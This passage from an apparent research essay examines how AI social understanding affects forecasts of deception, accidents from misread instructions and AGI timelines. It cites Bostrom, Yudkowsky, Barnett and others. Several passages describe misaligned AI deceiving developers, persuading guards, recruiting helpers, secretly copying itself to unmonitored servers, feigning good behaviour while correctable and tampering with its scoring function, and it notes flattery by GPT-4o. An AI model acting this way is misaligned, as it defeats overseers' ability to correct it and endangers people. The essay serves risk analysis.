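The reply also has a weakness, because it assumes, but does not show, that tests of understanding would improve forecasts for new people and topics. To check this, researchers could give a range of models a test of applied theory of mind, measure how well each model manipulates people on several topics, and then try to predict the results on another topic. If the theory-of-mind scores don't improve a prediction based on the other topics, regulators can reasonably leave out the test and spend the money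 on trials that cover more people and topics and run for many more months.

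## Forecasts of catastrophic risk

Researchers can measure how many people a chatbot talks into buying a supplement, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, such as an AI system killing a large part of humanity or escaping human control for good. Forecasts of catastrophe depend more on arguments about what future systems will be able to do and what they will try to do. Social understanding enters those arguments in three ways:

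- **Deception:** it could help a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, to deceive people or recruit them.
- **Misreading:** it could prevent accidents in which a system misunderstands what people want.
- **Timing:** it could be a sign that AI with broad human-level ability is near, which would leave less time to prepare.

So a forecaster who learns that models understand people better than expected doesn't yet know whether to worry more or less.

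### Deceiving and recruiting people

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six abilities that could help an AI system gain power, along with hacking and technological research. A system confined to one computer might persuade its guards to connect it to the internet, or win supporters who act on its behalf. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, includes deception and persuasion among the capabilities developers should test for. Deception, as the paper describes it, includes predicting how a lie will affect someone and keeping track of what to withhold, which are applications of theory of mind. It also includes impersonating a human, for which skill at imitating language may be enough.

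Recruiting people probably requires less understanding of them than deceiving them for long. A system looking for helpers can approach a million people and needs only a few to agree, so it can make up for poor understanding by asking more people, as email scammers do. But a system that hides a plan from its developers has to avoid alarming any of them. If fifty engineers read its reports and one notices that its explanation of an outage makes no sense, they may shut it down. Weak social understanding is therefore some reassurance about long-term concealment but much less about recruitment. However, someone among the million will probably talk to a journalist, so mass recruitment suits a system that no longer needs secrecy.

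In the game where models moved characters between rooms to control what the characters believed, all six models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive sign. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the best of the models, so it may be closing. The gap also isn't evidence of honesty, because people found false beliefs harder to produce too. To create one, a player has to control what a character doesn't see.

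Slater and colleagues judge that planning what others will believe is almost certainly necessary for a system to achieve a misaligned goal covertly, but not sufficient. The system would also have to pursue its plan coherently over many steps, among people who don't always follow instructions. The game can't show when a model would choose to deceive anyone, since the researchers set the goals. Planning what others will believe may not even be necessary, because a system could secretly copy itself to an unmonitored server without working out what any particular person believes.

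Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects misaligned systems to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property rather than rely on secrecy or force. He argues that people could gain from this trade, as they do from trading with one another. Social skill would then help these systems mainly in open argument. This is less reassuring if they argue much better than we do, because a system that can persuade a legislature to grant it property rights might also win rights that are very bad for everyone else.

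### A wish that leaves too much out

The worry about accidents from misread instructions is much older. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* retells the myth of Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth and withers but cannot die. In such stories, the harm comes from the difference between what someone wished for and what they meant.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a mindless genie called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome survives. The probability of a reset depends on what has happened. In his example, the user's elderly mother is in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user gives it a picture of her and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

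If r(o) is the probability of a reset after outcome o, the device changes the probability of that outcome as follows:

P′(o) ∝ P(o) × (1 − r(o))

Suppose firefighters had a 1% chance of carrying the mother to the pavement, and an explosion had a 0.1% chance of throwing her across the street. The pump resets 99.9% of the futures with firefighters, because the pavement is close, but only 90% of the futures with an explosion. The probability that the rescue happens and is not reset is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and for the explosion it is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The rescue began ten times as likely as the explosion and is now a tenth as likely. This result requires no malice, because the pump's reset rule gives no weight to whether she is alive.

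Forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem, because she might fall from a window and break her neck. The user also doesn't want her to be burned or traumatised, and would sacrifice the family dog to save her but would prefer not to. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

A firefighter who hears "Get my mother out!" knows without being told that the mother should be brought out alive. On Grice's account, the speaker can leave out "alive" because a cooperative hearer will supply it. It doesn't follow that an AI system that is good at inferring what speakers mean would be safe, or even that a system unable to understand the request would be too stupid to be dangerous.

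Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* rejects this conclusion. It argues that developers have to give a system its goal before it is clever enough to understand what they mean. The system may later understand them perfectly and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Yudkowsky and Bensinger are associated, has compared this to contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

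### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4 usually did what its users meant, and many people took this as a refutation of MIRI. Barnett (2023) makes a more careful case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He agrees that MIRI's researchers always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But he argues that they also expected difficulty with what they called value identification, obtaining a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system's private understanding isn't enough for this, since the system might lie or say nothing.

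The design that people had in mind looks like this:

a* = argmaxₐ E[V(outcome of a)]

V scores each outcome, and the system chooses the action a with the highest expected score. The design is safe only if V matches what people value and the system actually maximises V. Barnett thinks that MIRI expected both conditions to be hard to meet, and that GPT-4 is evidence that the first is easier than MIRI expected. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and generally get a reasonable answer.

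Barnett supports his history with quotations from Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called the scene a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Bensinger has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be this good at language so early, before it could match people in science.

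Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, he restated his argument without relying on MIRI's terms. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected a system to pursue its goal so rigidly that it caused a disaster, such as destroying everything to make paperclips. Language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend, so he thinks this worry was misguided as applied to current models.

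### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to people who present the parable as proof that he expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He says the parable is about how much a system's goals must specify, which is different from what the system can predict. Barnett had already denied making that mistake, though he has since admitted that careless wording led readers to think he had. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether each side has misread the other.

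The more important disagreement is over whether a function that people can consult makes it easier to give a system the right motives. Barnett's side can argue that it does, because developers would only have to make the system do what the function recommends, which is a much shorter instruction than all of human morality.

Critics reply that a programmer could also write a short instruction to telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the plan, while a language model could check each step as the system proposed it. But the ability to check each step doesn't explain why the system would obey the answer. A system that seeks approval, for example, could follow the function's recommendations or tamper with the function.

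A function that scores plans about as well as a person does can also be unsafe for a powerful system to maximise. Suppose it gives a top score to one terrible plan in every 10,000. Someone who considers five plans has about a 0.05% chance of seeing one of these mistakes. A system that searches a million plans will find about a hundred, and they will be among its highest-scoring plans. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and that Yudkowsky's own parable requires only the judgements its user would make. This is a good reply about what the parable says, but it doesn't make the search safer. The danger depends largely on whether future systems will search that hard for high scores, which current chatbots mostly don't do.

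Whether models judge as well as people do is also an empirical question. GPT-5 called most of the unaware characters in *SimpleToM* unreasonable. A model that blames Mary for unknowingly buying mouldy crisps does not yet judge much like an average person, at least in cases that depend on what somebody knew. In 2023, Barnett offered to bet that models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. Whether he would have won may depend on how many of the test cases involved people who, like Mary, were unaware of a relevant fact.

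His restated argument relies on what models do as well as what they say, and treats a model's consistently doing what people want as reason to believe that it wants to help them. But a system with other goals would also have reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Models also do not always act on what they have inferred, as with Qwen's unrequested feedback and GPT-4o's flattery. These look like habits from training rather than signs of a secret plan, but in both cases the model had an ability and did not use it for the user's benefit.

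Language models should therefore lower estimates of the risk that an AI system will take its instructions absurdly literally. It is much less clear how much they should lower estimates of the risk from a system with the wrong goals, because Barnett's evidence mostly concerns whether models can tell what people want. It is only weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do once nobody could correct it.

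### Which effect is larger

Better social understanding is useful to a system that is trying to help. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that a system built for limited tasks could be safer partly because it can ask its user questions before and during a task, provided that it recognises when the task is ambiguous. Suppose a hospital manager tells a system to clear out the records of patients who have left, meaning those who have moved to another hospital. If the system takes "left" to include everyone who has gone home and misses the narrower reading, it will delete all their records without asking.

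Winnie Street's *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) treats theory of mind as both an opportunity and a risk. It could help a model to work out what its user's goal is, for example, but it could also help in competition between parties whose interests conflict. To compare the benefits with the dangers, let m be the probability that a powerful system is misaligned, A the probability of a catastrophic accident if it isn't, and D the probability that it succeeds in a harmful deception if it is:

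Risk = (1 − m) × A + m × D

In an invented example, better social understanding halves A from 2% to 1%, but raises D from 10% to 30%.

| Probability that the system is misaligned | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

With these figures, the improvement makes people safer if m is below about 4.8% and less safe if m is higher. Two forecasters who agree completely about what a model understands could still disagree about whether an improvement is welcome, because they have different views of the model's goals. Someone persuaded by Barnett might add that good social understanding also lowers m, since it is easier to teach a system values it already understands. Yudkowsky would expect that effect to be small.

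The calculation leaves out people who use a well-behaved system to deceive others. It also assumes that A and D change together. Developers might be able to separate them, for instance by training a system to ask about ambiguous instructions without training it to plan what other people will believe. But both abilities depend on tracking what somebody knows, so they may be difficult to separate completely.

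### What the timing forecasts measure

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive rarely use tests of social understanding. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, which is an AI system that could do all of the coding at a company developing advanced AI. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, uses three kinds of evidence:

- Task length: how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it about half the time.
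- Uplift: how much faster people work when they use AI.
- Revenue: how much AI companies earn.

For uplift, forecasters roughly look at how it grows with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They extend the trend to the level of uplift they would expect from an Automated Coder, find the compute required, and estimate when a company will have it. They make a separate forecast from each kind of evidence and combine the forecasts in a weighted mixture. For example, if uplift had half the weight and gave a 60% chance by some date, and the other two had a quarter each and gave 40%, the combined chance would be 50%. In the actual forecast, uplift gets the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

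Extrapolating task length is simpler. If models can do tasks of length h and the length doubles every d months, they will reach length H after this many months:

t = d × log₂(H ÷ h)

Going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, takes seven doublings. That would take 28 months at four months per doubling, or about 21 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one participant said that clear evidence of doublings getting faster would mean much shorter timelines, but that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than task length. Revenue might also be useful evidence, for example if AI for coding seemed about to earn more than all software engineers combined.

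Social understanding affects these measures only indirectly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Some of that may come from people who pay for ChatGPT because they enjoy talking to it. Uplift may also depend a little on understanding people, because a programmer saves more time if the model can work out what a vague request means. But a model that writes excellent code could still do well on all three measures even if it didn't understand jokes.

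The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts for something much broader, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including social work, family mediation and psychotherapy as well as software engineering. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

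The word "every" is what makes a social deficit so important. If Tⱼ is the year in which AI meets the standard in occupation j, then:

T(AGI) = the latest of all the Tⱼ

The date of the Automated Coder depends on coding alone. Suppose AI could replace a company's coders in 2029, and would pass the 90th percentile in software engineering in 2030, law in 2033 and family mediation in 2042. If no other occupation takes longer, AGI arrives in 2042. A breakthrough that brought mediation forward to 2031 would bring AGI forward to 2033, because law would then be the last occupation. A setback that delayed mediation to 2050 would delay AGI to 2050. Neither change would affect the date of the Automated Coder.

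For the same reason, a model's ability to write like Moshfegh is very weak evidence that AGI is near under this definition. The model may be better than most professionals at one part of a novelist's job. Even good scores on theory-of-mind tests would not show whether a model could keep two divorcing parents in the room for an hour.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a later milestone, AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a lack of social understanding should delay that as well. But the delay might be short, because an Automated Coder could speed up AI research, which might fix the social weakness within months. Social skill could be harder to improve this way, since it takes months to find out whether a mediator's advice was good, whereas a program can test its own code in seconds.

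Experts disagree about how much faster progress would become. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow in several hypothetical scenarios of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wanted to find where they disagreed most. There are reasons to expect automated AI research to transform the economy, but some people doubt the effects would be so dramatic. Someone who expects rapid acceleration can think of the social deficit as a delay of perhaps a year or two, while someone who doesn't might expect it to last for decades.

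### Catastrophe without social skill

AI could cause a catastrophe before AGI arrives, even if AGI is a long way off. A system could attack the computers that run power stations or hospitals without understanding the people who work there, because a vulnerability in a program doesn't depend on its author's state of mind. A system that automates AI research could also help to build a more dangerous successor, which might have the social skills that the first system lacks.

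Developers already treat some of these capabilities as dangerous in themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*). Both decisions were about what the models can do to computer systems, so a poor score on a faux pas test would not have changed them.

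One objection is that many attacks begin by tricking an employee into revealing a password. But a system may be able to do this with a convincing email and enough attempts, or avoid the employee by finding a flaw in the software. Another objection is that a takeover would eventually require people, if only to repair the machines. But a system with money can hire people, and most contractors will work for a client they aren't close to if they are paid on time.

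Social weakness in an AI system could still help defenders, because a system that misjudges its developers may reveal its intentions early, while it is easy to stop. But this helps only if the system has to fool someone before it can do serious damage, which becomes less likely as its hacking skills improve.

An AI system may be particularly dangerous if its coding ability develops well before its social understanding. It would resemble the Outcome Pump more closely than GPT-4 does, because it could do a great deal but would have a poor idea of what people had left unsaid. Slow progress on social understanding could therefore delay AGI and still increase the risk of an accident. A forecaster reassured by low theory-of-mind scores would have considered deception and timing but overlooked the risk that a system will misread what people want.

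The table sets out how each possible answer about models' social understanding would affect a forecast.

| Possible answer | Deception and recruitment | Accidents from misreading | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models imitate people well but understand little about them | Impersonation and mass recruitment remain possible, but long concealment is harder | More likely, especially if the models are powerful coders | AGI comes later, with little effect on the Automated Coder |
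| Models know what people believe and want but often fail to use it | Concealment often fails, though better prompts or training might change this quickly | Reminders and checks prevent some of them | AGI comes somewhat later |
| Models understand people in some settings but not in others | A reassuring test in one setting may not apply in another | Most likely in unfamiliar settings | AGI waits for the occupation in which models are weakest |
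| Models understand people, use it reliably and want to help | Risk comes mainly from people who misuse them | Much less likely | A major obstacle to AGI is gone |
| Models understand people and use it reliably, but have other goals | The most dangerous case | Little protection, because the harm would be deliberate | A major obstacle to AGI is gone |
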